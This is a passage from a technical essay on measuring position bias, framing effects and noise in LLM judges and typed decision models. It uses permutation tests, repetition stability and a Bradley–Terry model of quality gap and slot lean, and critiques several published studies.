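A judge with no framing effect can still show a small excess by chance, so Lukassen and colleagues run a permutation test. If changing the prompt has no effect, swapping the answer to the changed prompt with the repeated answer to the original makes no systematic difference. The program randomly chooses which of an item's answers to treat as the repetition and recalculates the excess, repeating this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the excess is at least as large, in either direction, as the observed one.

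With one changed prompt per item, as in the swap test, this is much like testing whether a coin is fair. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs. On 12 of them, only the answer after the swap differs from the first answer, and on four, only the repeated answer does. If the swap had no effect, each of these 16 pairs would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. An excess of 8 percentage points on 100 pairs is therefore weak evidence that the swap has an effect.

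The test misses the same effects as the excess. If a claimed majority makes an undecided judge (p = 0.5) certain (q = 1), the expected excess is zero, and adding items would not help the test detect the effect.

When a judge rarely changes its verdicts at random, a few changed verdicts are enough for statistical significance. Excluding the test of broken reasoning, 81 of the 88 combinations of TDM and test had a significant excess of changed verdicts. The team therefore calls a result a bias only if the whole 95% interval for the excess is above 5 verdicts per 100, and 43 of the 88 combinations meet that threshold.

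### How much the judges react to a swap

The swap results show the correction most clearly. TDMs are marked with an asterisk.

| Judge | Changed after swap | Changed on repeat | Excess per 100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4.1% | 37 (32 to 42) |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 4.6% | 21 (17 to 25) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 1.8% | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 3.6% | 3 (1 to 6) |
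| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3.0% | 1 (−1 to 3) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9.3% | 6 (2 to 9) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 8.9% | 6 (2 to 10) |
| Jev* | 10% | 1.8% | 8 (6 to 11) |
| Clef* | 14% | 0.0% | 14 (11 to 17) |
| Solar Decide* | 24% | 9.5% | 15 (11 to 20) |
| Tev1* | 24% | 0.0% | 24 (20 to 29) |

The one-frame problem largely disappears in this test because the team shuffled the order of the responses in the original prompts, putting the better response first in half of them. The repeated prompts are therefore a mix of both orders, and the excess averages (p − q)² over many pairs. In the other tests, the team always repeated the unchanged prompt, so the excess has the one-frame form.

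Because the swap excess is a squared shift, the average shift lies between the last column and the first. That is 1 to 4 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3 to 5 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so order hardly affects these judges. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, the range is 6 to 15 points. The result for these two is unclear because their intervals extend to 9 and 10, well above the paper's threshold of 5, so its practical guide goes too far in saying that no 2026 LLM judge has a position bias.

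The same reasoning applies to the comparison between Clef and Qwen3.8-27B, the language model it was built from. Swapping the order changes nearly the same share of verdicts for both, 13.9% for Clef and 14.8% for Qwen. Clef's excess over its flip rate on identical prompts is more than twice Qwen's because Qwen changes more verdicts when the prompt stays the same. Clef changes so few verdicts on identical prompts that its average shift must be about 14 points, while Qwen's could be anywhere from 6 to 15. The experiment therefore does not show that turning Qwen into Clef made it more sensitive to order.

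Excess disagreement can also distinguish noise from leans in opposite directions, which a position preference score near zero cannot. Perplexity Decider, another of the TDMs, changes 8% of its verdicts after a swap, but the share of verdicts for the second slot stays the same. It never changed a verdict on a repeated prompt in this part of the experiment, so noise doesn't explain the changes. It must favor the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

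The correction for random flips is sometimes missing where it would help. The team also sent each TDM the same text in a different layout, with each response in its own field. This changed 10.4% of Solar Decide's verdicts and 9.4% of Clef Flash's. Solar Decide changes about 5% of its verdicts even on identical prompts (pooling the two sets of items), so roughly half of its changes are probably noise. Clef Flash repeats every verdict on identical prompts, so all of its changes come from the layout.

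### Can the excess overstate a bias?

Lukassen and colleagues argue that their excess may understate a bias but never overstates it. They assume that the altered prompt and chance can each change a verdict. With two possible answers, a verdict changed by both ends up where it started. Suppose the altered prompt changes 20 of 100 verdicts and chance independently changes 10 of 100. Chance reverses two of the 20 changes and adds eight among the other 80, for 26 visible changes. Subtracting the 10 that occur on repetition leaves an excess of 16, below the true 20. Without independence, the number of verdicts changed by both may be larger or smaller than two, but it can't be negative, so the excess never rises above 20.

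The team states that its argument requires chance to change as many verdicts on altered prompts as on repeated ones. Choice probabilities allow a check that doesn't depend on this condition. The one-frame excess is (q − p)(1 − 2p), and 1 − 2p lies between −1 and 1, so the expected excess can't exceed the size of the shift, |p − q|. If "bias" means this shift in choice probability, the claim is correct for any labeler.

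The excess flip rate is not a correct measure of bias if "bias" means the share of verdicts that the altered prompt reliably reverses. Suppose a judge always picks X on the original prompt and picks X 60% of the time on the altered one. The excess over the original prompt's 0% flip rate is 40%, but the altered prompt reliably reverses no verdicts, because X is still the judge's usual answer on every pair. The 40% arises because chance changes more verdicts on the altered prompt than on the original.

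The study can't rule out that altering a prompt makes the judge's verdicts noisier, because it sent each altered prompt only once. This is most plausible for emotional rewrites. The original pairs in that test were easy, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated 99.6% of its verdicts on the set they came from. On the harder pairs from real user questions, it repeated 96.4%. If an emotional rewrite turns an easy pair into a hard one, some of the judge's 29 excess changes per 100 may be noise that the rewrite created.

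The paper should warn more strongly that the excess understates the framing effect. The team estimates that the excess is about 18% too low for its least consistent judges, assuming that chance and the altered prompt act independently. In the two examples with q = 1, the excess was zero and −12% for shifts of 50 and 20 points. Those cases are extreme, but independence is doubtful in general because noise and framing effects are both concentrated on close calls. The team says such overlap would lower the excess further.

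Flips by different judges also overlap, which is some evidence that they are not random. When a TDM or a 2026 LLM judge flips on a prompt, a judge of the other kind also flips 27% of the time, compared with 10% on prompts where the first did not flip. But random flips could also overlap this way if both judges are noisy on the same close calls.

### Does high repetition stability rule out chance?

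Shi and colleagues treated a repetition stability (RS) above 0.85 as evidence that a judge's flips after a swap are not random. When a judge can give only two answers, their three-trial RS scores convert to a repeat disagreement rate of 2(1 − RS). This rate is directly comparable with the flip rate after a swap, which is 1 minus position consistency (PC).

| Judge on MT-Bench | Repetition stability | Repeat disagreement | Changed after swap | Difference |
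|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0% | 24% | 24 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.96 | 8% | 30% | 22 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 22% | 43% | 21 points |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 18% | 12 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 8% | 18% | 10 points |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 20% | 24% | 4 points |

GPT-4o's flips are almost all due to order. Noise can account for nearly half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's flips, even though Shi and colleagues call its stability of 0.96 near-perfect. Noise accounts for most of o1-mini's flips. On the other benchmark, DevBench, the same calculation gives o1-mini a repeat disagreement of 14% and a flip rate of 16%. A stability above 0.85 therefore doesn't prove that a judge's flips come from order, though they do for most judges in the table.

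One reason the calculation is approximate is that the paper is inconsistent about whether MT-Bench permitted ties. If it did, three trials could produce three different answers, and 2(1 − RS) would be slightly too high. The true repeat disagreement would then be between 1.5(1 − RS) and 2(1 − RS), which is 6% to 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% to 20% for o1-mini. The overall result would not change.

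The two columns also come from different samples. The flip rate covers all 2,400 pairs, but the stability score covers only 96, from three questions in each of eight categories and four of the 30 models. If those four models were clearly better or worse than the reference model, their pairs were easier to judge than average, and the repeat disagreement underestimates the rate for the whole benchmark. The paper counts 576 judgments for this part, which matches 96 pairs judged three times in both orders. If the judgments were collected that way, the stability score averages over both orders, as the subtraction requires. The comparison also assumes that the swap test used the same temperature as the repeated trials.

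The calculation helps to settle whether GPT-4's flips come from noise or from order effects in opposite directions, which its near-zero preference fairness score (PF) cannot show. Noise accounts for about 6 of the 18 percentage points. Most of the rest must be real order effects that favor the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

### The four labelers on every metric

The four imaginary labelers show how the metrics relate. The values below are averages over many pairs like the example. The paraphrase flip rate assumes that X always comes first and that the rewording does not change any labeler's choice probability.

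| Metric | Coin | First-slot | Leaning | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking X, X first and Y first | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| Repetition stability, many trials | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Repetition stability, three trials | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Modal flip rate, many trials | 50% | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Repeat disagreement, average of both orders | 50% | 0% | 25% | 42% |
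| Paraphrase flip rate | 50% | 0% | 18% | 42% |
| Flip rate after a swap | 50% | 100% | 26% | 42% |
| Position consistency | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| First-slot share | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Position preference score (PF) | 0 | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Excess after a swap, only X-first repeated | 0% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Excess after a swap, only Y-first repeated | 0% | 100% | −6% | 0% |
| Excess after a swap, both orders repeated | 0% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
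| Majority answer reverses after a swap | no majority | yes | no | no |

The first-slot labeler has the best possible scores for repetition stability and paraphrase flips, although its answers contain no information about the options.

The leaning labeler's choice probability shifts by 10 points, but its two-order excess is only 1%, the difference between a flip rate of 26% and a repeat disagreement of 25%. Detecting a difference that small takes a very large sample. The one-order excess is 8% or −6%, depending on which order the researcher repeats. PF detects the shift more easily here because the labeler leans the same way on every pair. If it favored the first slot on half the pairs and the second on the other half, PF would be zero, but the excess would still be 1%.

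### Comparing probabilities instead of verdicts

A researcher who can read a model's internal probabilities can measure p and q directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers. If a judge replies with a single letter, the probability it assigns to that letter is its choice probability at a temperature of 1. The researcher can read this probability once in each order and convert both readings to the probability of choosing X. The difference between the two is the shift on that pair, with almost no noise to subtract.

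Lukassen and colleagues measured changes in probability for the TDMs but could not for the LLM judges, which replied in text. They found that counting only verdict flips misses many of the effects. In the tests with swapped responses, claimed majorities, emotional tones and citations on the worse response, the median TDM's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts, about as often as the verdict flipped.

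To judge whether a shift is large, the team compares it with a noise floor, the average absolute change in probability when it repeats the prompt. The floor is 0.003 for the median TDM and about 0.10 for Solar Decide. The two measures are not fully comparable, because the shift averages positive and negative changes, which can cancel, while the floor averages absolute changes. A shift can therefore be real even if it is smaller than the floor. It can also be close to zero when the frame has a large effect. For example, Perplexity Decider's probabilities for the second slot moved by only −0.01 on average, although 8% of its verdicts flipped. Comparing the average absolute change under the frame with the same floor would detect such effects.

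A model's reported probability is not always its choice probability. A TDM that reports 0.6 for X will choose X every time, a choice probability of 1, because its verdict is whichever option has the higher number. The reported number matters if a developer uses it as a score, such as a training reward, and the verdict matters if the developer collects labels. Models also differ in calibration. On pairs from real user questions, Solar Decide was 90% sure of its verdicts on average but right about 67% of the time, so a 0.10 shift in its reported probability is not equivalent to the same shift in a better-calibrated model.

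Three of the eight TDMs always return option A when both options have a probability of exactly 0.5. Counting these answers as verdicts would make ties look like a preference for the first slot, so the team left them out.

Judges that explain themselves before answering are harder to measure this way. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared judges with and without a written explanation. They measured the spread of each judge's probabilities as a standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5 with two possible answers. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on one benchmark, the spread was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one, so the model was almost certain of its verdict after writing an explanation.

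That certainty applies only to the one explanation the judge wrote. Suppose a judge could write any of four equally likely explanations, three ending with X at 99% and one with X at 1%. Its choice probability is about 75%, though each reading is nearly certain. Someone who reads the probability after one explanation in each order would see either no shift or a 98-point shift, and could mistake ordinary variation between explanations for a large order effect. Sampling several explanations in each order and averaging the probabilities avoids this, but brings back some of the extra computation that repeated answers require.

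Probabilities also help when a judge contradicts itself after a swap, because they show how strong each preference is. Suppose it gives X a probability of 0.9 when X is first and 0.4 when Y is first. The two verdicts are X and Y, which many researchers record as a tie, but the average probability is 0.65, which favors X. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested both methods with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that often contradicted itself, and gave half credit for ties. Combining the verdicts gave 56.7% agreement with human preferences on one benchmark and 57.5% on another, while averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner gave 73.1% and 78.1%.

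The gains for TDMs were much smaller. Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging the two orders changed accuracy by −0.2 to 3.8 points, and only Tev1's improvement was clearly more than chance. They compared the average with a single verdict from one order, which is a stronger baseline than two verdicts that often cancel into a tie. Averaging also can't recover a preference the labeler doesn't have. For example, the first-slot labeler's average is 0.5 on every pair.

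## How the metrics depend on the quality gap between the options

The four hypothetical labelers all judged the same kind of pair, in which X was moderately better than Y. Real datasets mix easy pairs with close ones, and the mix affects a labeler's scores. If one answer is excellent and the other is nonsense, even a labeler that strongly favors the first slot will usually pick the good answer in both orders. A slight preference for a slot can decide the choice when the answers are equally good. Two studies can therefore report very different flip rates for the same labeler if one uses more close pairs.

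### A gap and a lean

A simple model describes each pair with two numbers, the quality gap d and the slot lean b. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of picking X divided by the chance of picking Y. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of picking X, 2 means 88% and 4 means 98%. The log-odds of picking X are

d + b when X is first

d − b when X is second

A positive d means X is better, and a positive b means the labeler favors the first slot. Both use the same units, so a slot bias of 1 cancels a quality gap of 1.

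Without the lean, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and d is the difference between the two scores, r(X) − r(Y). Statisticians who apply that model to sports often add a similar constant for home advantage.

The gap d is the quality difference this labeler perceives, relative to the labeler's noise. The noisy labeler, which picks X 70% of the time in either order, has a d of about 0.85 and no lean. A more careful labeler would produce the same numbers on a pair closer in quality. The leaning labeler has a d of about 1.8 and a b of about 0.4.

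The table gives the expected scores for five combinations of gap and lean.

| d | b | Picks X, X first | Picks X, Y first | Position consistency | PF | Share of flips that favor the first slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.39 | −0.46 | 88% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 0.79 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% | 0.71 | −0.22 | 88% |
| 4 | 1 | 99% | 95% | 0.95 | −0.04 | 88% |

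The labeler in the last row has higher consistency than the one in the third row because its pairs are easier, even though it has a slot lean and the other has none. PF also shrinks as the gap grows, even when the lean stays at 1. The excess disagreement falls even faster, from 21% at a gap of 0 to 5% at a gap of 2 and 0.2% at a gap of 4.

Only the last column is unaffected by the gap. A primacy flip has probability p(1 − q) and a recency flip q(1 − p). The ratio of the two is the odds of picking X when it is first divided by the odds when it is second, which is e²ᵇ whatever d is. A researcher can therefore estimate the lean from the number of primacy pairs P and recency pairs R:

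b = ½ ln(P/R)

Shi and colleagues criticized the share of flips that favor one slot because it ignores consistent pairs, and it is a poor measure of how much harm a lean does. But the share is a good way to compare leans across datasets of different difficulty, as long as the lean is the same on every pair and there are enough flips to count.

A labeler with no randomness, like a model at temperature zero, picks X whenever the log-odds are positive. It therefore flips exactly when d + b and d − b have opposite signs, which happens when |d| is smaller than |b|. If its lean b is 1 and the gaps in a hard dataset are spread evenly between 0 and 2, it flips on half the pairs and its position consistency is 0.5. On an easier dataset with gaps spread evenly between 0 and 10, the same labeler flips on a tenth of the pairs and its consistency is 0.9.

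Turning off sampling raises position consistency on easy pairs and lowers it on hard ones. With a lean of 1, consistency rises from 0.71 to 1 when the quality gap is 2, and falls from 0.39 to 0 when the gap is 0.

### Why both orders are needed, and what forced choices hide

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this model to combine labels from humans and LLM judges. Each pair has a preference strength θ and a tie strength τ, and each judge has a position bias β. When X is first, the probabilities of the verdicts X, tie and Y are proportional to e^(θ+β), e^τ and e^(−θ−β). When Y is first, β changes sign. The tie term cancels in the ratio of X to Y, so the log-odds of X over Y are 2θ + 2β when X is first and 2θ − 2β when Y is first. In the notation used here, d is 2θ and b is 2β.

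The two log-odds add up to 2d and differ by 2b, so solving for the gap d and the lean b requires both. If a judge picks the first response 88% of the time on a pair, its log-odds are 2, which could come from a gap of 2 and no lean, or from no gap and a lean of 2. Randomizing the order across many pairs reveals an average lean, because the lean raises the first-slot share above one half, but it doesn't separate the gap from the lean on any single pair.

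Zhang and colleagues also prove that forced choices hide ties. If labelers pick X half the time, half of them may firmly prefer X and the other half Y, or they may all consider the options equal and guess. Any rate of ties fits the same data. In a simulation of 1,000 pairs, the team randomly relabeled each tie as X or Y. The model's estimate of the tie probability stayed about 0.1 too low regardless of the number of pairs, but the error vanished when labelers could answer "tie".

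The team then estimated the lean of three real judges, which compared summaries of news articles at temperature zero. The table shows these estimates converted to b, next to the values that the formula above gives from the published flip counts.

| Judge | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Lean b, *BayesJudge* | Lean b, from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
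| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.14 | −1.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −4.70 | −3.34 |

The simple formula nearly reproduces the first two estimates. The third differs because it depends on a single primacy pair, but both values describe an extreme lean. With a lean of −3.34, a judge would pick the answer in the first slot half the time only if an unbiased judge would pick it 97% of the time.

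These estimates assume that a judge has one lean for all pairs. At temperature zero, such a judge could flip in only one direction, but all three judges flipped in both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Zhang and colleagues call effectively position-invariant, chose the same slot in both orders on 106 pairs. Its leans probably differ between pairs and largely cancel out, as they can in a position preference score. The method can also understate a strong lean. In the simulation, the estimate for a judge with β set to 2.0 settled at 1.40, which the team describes as accurate.

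### When the gap comes from the same judgments

The model predicts that position consistency rises with the quality gap, and Shi and colleagues report that it does. They had judges compare each model's answers with a baseline, then plotted the judges' position consistency against the model's overall win rate. The points form a U shape, with consistency lowest for models that win about half the time. They concluded that judges are more consistent when the answers differ more in quality.

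Shi and colleagues calculated the win rate from the same judgments as the consistency, however, and this alone produces much of the U. Suppose a judge compares a model's answers with the baseline's on n questions, in both orders. The model wins both times on W questions, loses both times on L, ties both times on T, and gets inconsistent verdicts on I. Shi and colleagues count ties and inconsistent verdicts as half a win:

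win rate = (W + ½T + ½I)/n

Their quality gap is the distance of the win rate from one half. Because W, L, T and I add up to n, subtracting one half leaves (W − L)/2n, so the gap is |W − L|/2n. Position consistency is (W + L + T)/n, which can't be smaller than |W − L|/n. Therefore

position consistency ≥ 2 × gap

A model with a gap of 0.4 must have a position consistency of at least 0.8, and one with the largest possible gap, 0.5, must have a consistency of 1. Both limits would hold even if the verdicts were made up.

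The measured gap also shrinks when a judge is inconsistent. Suppose a model's answers are better than the baseline's on every question. One judge flips on 10% of the pairs and picks the better answer both times on the rest. The win rate is 95%, the gap is 0.45 and the consistency is 0.9. A second judge flips on 40% of the same pairs, so the win rate is 80%, the gap is 0.3 and the consistency is 0.6. If we plotted consistency against the measured gap for these two judges, consistency would appear to rise with the quality gap, even though both judged the same answers.

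Shi and colleagues also found that judgments become fairer, with PF closer to zero, as the gap widens. This trend is partly arithmetic too, because the absolute value of PF can't exceed 1 minus position consistency, and so can't exceed 1 minus twice the gap. The same arithmetic partly explains why the gap helped to predict consistency and PF in the regression.

The gap is computed over all of a model's comparisons, so a model that wins half of them easily and loses the other half badly has a gap of zero, even though none of its pairs was close.

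Yagubyan's comparison of easy and hard questions is circular because it sorts them by flip rate, which guarantees a contrast. Questions with an average flip rate below 10% count as easy, and the rest as hard. Yagubyan presents the resulting averages, 2.9% for easy questions and 23.6% for hard ones, as a large difference. The topics of the two groups are more informative. Knowledge, roleplay and extraction questions are mostly easy, while coding, writing and reasoning questions are mostly hard. However, with two to four questions per topic, the differences between topics were not statistically significant for either judge.

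Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.40 between their model's uncertainty about a pair and how much people disagree on it. The model's inputs include those people's labels, so some correlation was bound to appear.

### Gaps measured independently

The conclusion may still be true despite the circularity, but testing it requires a measure of the gap that doesn't use the judge's own verdicts. The best available measure comes from *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), which tested six small judges on two collections of texts that people had already assessed. CLEAR contains reading passages for schools. Teachers chose which of two passages students would understand more easily, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into a score for each passage. ASAP 2.0 contains student essays that people rated from 1 to 6. Brocai and Becker took 200 texts from each collection,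 asked each judge to compare pairs in both orders, and grouped the pairs by the difference between the human scores.

| Judge | Consistency, CLEAR, closest quarter | Consistency, CLEAR, widest quarter | Consistency, ASAP, same rating | Consistency, ASAP, 2+ points apart | Flips favoring first slot, CLEAR | Flips favoring first slot, ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 61% | 21% |
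| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 99% | 86% |

In both collections, every judge was more consistent on pairs with wide quality gaps than on pairs with narrow ones. This is strong evidence that consistency rises with the gap, because the judges had no influence on how the pairs were grouped.

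Gemma 3 4B behaves almost exactly like the labeler with a fixed lean and no randomness. It ran at temperature zero on a local computer, and all its flips favored the first slot. It flipped on 78% of the CLEAR pairs, so its lean outweighed the effect of the quality gap on those pairs. The other judges' leans depended on the task. GPT-5.4-mini favored the first slot on nearly all its CLEAR flips and the second on nearly all its ASAP flips. The prompts for the two tasks differed in length, wording and subject, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

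A judge's d can differ from the gap in human ratings. When d is zero, expected position consistency can't exceed 0.5, whatever the lean. Five of the six judges had a position consistency between 0.62 and 0.78 on essays with identical human ratings, so they must have perceived differences between many of them. Some of those differences may be real, because a six-point scale gives the same number to essays of slightly different quality. Others may be features that the judges reward and the human raters did not.

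Researchers can also create the gap themselves. In the material that Lukassen and colleagues took from Ye and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers to each question on mathematics or science and made one of them less clear and coherent. A second set consists of ordinary preference pairs from public training data, some of which may be close to equal. When the team repeated identical prompts, the least consistent judges improved most on the deliberately worsened answers:

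| Judge | Changed on repeat, ordinary pairs | Changed on repeat, worsened answers |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Decide | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.8% | 1.1% |

This supports the prediction that wide gaps reduce noise, but the two sets also differ in subject matter. The team swapped the responses only in the ordinary pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how the gap affects position bias.

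The sources of the two answers give a rougher measure of the quality gap. Among the ordinary pairs, Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models (TDMs) flipped most often when one answer came from GPT-4 and the other from its close relative GPT-4-Turbo. The odds of a flip were lowest, at 0.4 times as high, when one answer was tested code and the other was code written by open models. The flips include responses to all the team's alterations, not just to swaps, and the comparison adjusts for the TDMs' confidence. The two kinds of pair also differ in topic.

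Another way to estimate the quality gap is to have the judge score each answer separately and subtract. Yagubyan's judges scored each answer out of ten, 50 times, and the average difference within a pair was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both judges still gave steady verdicts on most of the 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. If the scores measured the gap well, most verdicts would have been close to coin flips.

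Yagubyan calls this a paradox and argues that forced choices create false certainty about differences that barely exist. But the judges could answer "tie", so they weren't forced to choose. The scores may be too coarse. Both models' answers averaged above 9, which leaves little room to express a difference that is obvious when the answers are side by side. Yagubyan's statistical test found no significant difference between the scores, but it compares the two answering models across all questions. One model could be clearly better on half the questions and worse on the rest, and the test would still find no difference. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats agreement between a judge's scores and its pairwise choices as a separate test of reliability, which is a good reason not to use one as the standard for the other.

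When no human ratings exist, disagreement among judges is an easy way to estimate the quality gap. Shi and colleagues found that, for more than half the pairs in MT-Bench, at least 12 of their 15 judges agreed, and that fewer than 2% of pairs had no majority answer. They suggest using the number of judges who agree to find pairs that are hard to judge. This number is only partly independent of any one judge, because it includes that judge's own vote and the other judges may share its biases.

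### Flips and the judge's own confidence

A TDM reports a probability with each verdict, so flips can be compared with the judge's confidence. Lukassen and colleagues made this comparison for every alteration except emotional tone and citations on the better response. Verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped 30% of the time, and those above 0.9 flipped 3% of the time. Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip. The two excluded alterations, which change the response itself, flipped even confident verdicts.

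The most relevant figures on answer order come from a study by Li and colleagues, which Lukassen and colleagues cite. When Li's team reversed the order of two answers, the TDM Jev changed 46% of the verdicts it had given with a probability below 0.6, but only three of the 1,293 it had given with a probability of 0.9 or more.

The model of gap and lean predicts this pattern. A TDM always returns the option with the higher probability, so it has almost no randomness. Suppose it favors the first slot and picks X, shown first, with log-odds of d + b, the gap plus the lean. Swapping the options lowers the log-odds by 2b, so the verdict flips if they started below 2b. Flipping a verdict with a probability of 0.9 (log-odds of 2.2) takes a lean of at least 1.1, while a lean of 0.2 is enough at 0.6 (log-odds of 0.4). Verdicts for the option in the second slot don't flip, because the swap moves that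 option to the favored slot. If about half the close verdicts go to each slot, about half of them should flip, and 46% did. The three flips among the confident verdicts suggest that Jev's lean rarely exceeds 1.1.

Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic, since any change that shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount will mainly flip verdicts that were near the threshold. Confidence in a single order measures d + b, not the quality gap alone, so a strong lean produces confident verdicts. The first-slot labeler is completely certain of every answer, and its verdict flips every time the order is swapped. Confidence therefore helps predict flips only for judges whose lean is already known to be small.

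Calibration also matters. On the ordinary preference pairs, the TDMs D1 and Clef were both right about 75% of the time, but D1's average confidence was 78% and Clef's was 93%. A rule that sends every verdict below 0.8 to a second judge would therefore affect the two very differently.

### Is a flip between near-equal options an error?

If two answers are equally good, neither choice is wrong, and it is unclear why a labeler that switches between them has made a mistake. Yagubyan counts every departure from a judge's majority verdict as an incorrect outcome, and warns that these departures, which average 13.6 per 100 questions, are frequent enough to reverse the ranking of models up to ten points apart. Brocai and Becker consider most such flips harmless.

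The Bradley–Terry model gives both outcomes of a close comparison nearly the same probability. Flipping a verdict from the better option to the worse one lowers the log probability of the data by exactly the quality gap, so a flip lowers it by 0.2 when the gap is 0.2 and by 4 when the gap is 4. Position consistency gives these flips equal weight, even though a flip on a close pair is weak evidence against the judge and has little effect on the fitted ranking, while a flip on a wide gap suggests a real mistake.

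Brocai and Becker support this with a simulation in which all judges agree with human choices 60% of the time and differ only in which pairs they disagree on. The judges that disagree on close pairs recover the human ranking much better than those that disagree on far pairs. This advantage shrinks when the judges agree with people more often.

The real judges show the same pattern. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of CLEAR pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, but their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). GPT-5.4-mini was about as consistent as GPT-5.4-nano and produced a much better ranking (0.83). Across the six judges and two collections, consistency on far pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.25 for close pairs and 0.56 for all pairs.

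Brocai and Becker conclude that overall consistency is too weak a signal for choosing a judge. Twelve data points don't support so strong a conclusion, because a correlation of 0.56 in a sample that small is compatible with a strong relationship. Consistency on far pairs also has a built-in advantage, because it partly reflects agreement with people. A judge that flips on texts people consider very different is probably missing the difference they see.

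Yagubyan's warning overstates the damage from random flips, because they partly cancel. The data imply a repeat disagreement rate of roughly 20%. If flips on different questions are independent, a model's number of wins on 100 questions would typically vary by about three between runs.

Flips cancel only if they are random or the orders are balanced. If the judge has a steady lean and the orders are unbalanced, the flips don't cancel, however many questions there are. Suppose model X is slightly better than model Y, with a gap of 0.2 on every question, and the judge has a lean of 1.

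| How often X is first | X's share of wins |
|---|---|
| Always | 77% |
| Half the time | 54% |
| 40% of the time | 49% |
| Never | 31% |

Without a lean toward the option shown first, X would win 55% of the time. Showing X first on 40% of the questions instead of 50% is enough to make Y, the worse model, win more often. If Y is always first, a ranking that ignores order adds the whole lean to Y's rating relative to X's. That lean is 174 points on the Elo scale that many leaderboards use. With a quality gap of 4 in log-odds, X would win 95% of the time even if it were never first. Close pairs therefore carry little information about quality, but a lean affects their ranking the most.

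Brocai and Becker's rankings avoid this problem because they use both orders and treat a flip as a tie. They say that their results don't show that bias is harmless, and that close pairs will matter more for leaderboards that compare models of similar strength. Their argument that flips do little harm applies to data with balanced orders, and a dataset that includes each pair only once is balanced only on average.

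The harm a flip does also depends on how the verdict is used. Lukassen and colleagues accept that flips on close pairs may do little harm to a ranking, but argue that every flip counts when a single verdict decides, for example, whether a filter keeps a text or what reward a model receives. Their argument is convincing when someone has a stake in the outcome, but less so for a filter choosing between two equally good texts, since it keeps a good text either way.

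A judge's lean toward one slot harms reward model training most on pairs that aren't close in quality. If two answers are equally good and their order is random, a label decided by slot is effectively a coin flip, which is what the Bradley–Terry model expects. But if X is better than Y by 2 in log-odds and the judge has a lean of 3 toward one slot, X wins only 63% of the labels instead of 88%, so the reward model would learn that a clearly better answer is only slightly better.

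The case for tolerance also assumes that flips express indifference, meaning that the labeler considers the options equally good. The options could instead be incomparable. In the pair of answers on why bread goes stale, X explains the chemistry better and Y gives better advice on storage. A labeler may have no settled view of which matters more, and the order may decide which quality it notices first. Neither a forced choice nor a "tie" option distinguishes indifference from incomparability. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use one label for ties, ambiguity and effective equivalence.

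Brocai and Becker counted each flip as a tie and looked for contradictions among groups of three texts. None of the judges produced a measurable share of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The most common contradiction, in 4% to 29% of groups, was that A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. They consider this reasonable, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. But philosophers use the same pattern to argue that some options are incomparable. If C is a slightly worse version of A, and both seem neither better nor worse than B, then B can't be exactly equal to both.

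A researcher could distinguish indifference from incomparability by improving one option in small steps. If the labeler was indifferent, the flips should stop soon after it can reliably tell the improved version from the original. If the options were incomparable, the flips should continue well beyond that point.

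## Measuring frame dependence in human labelers

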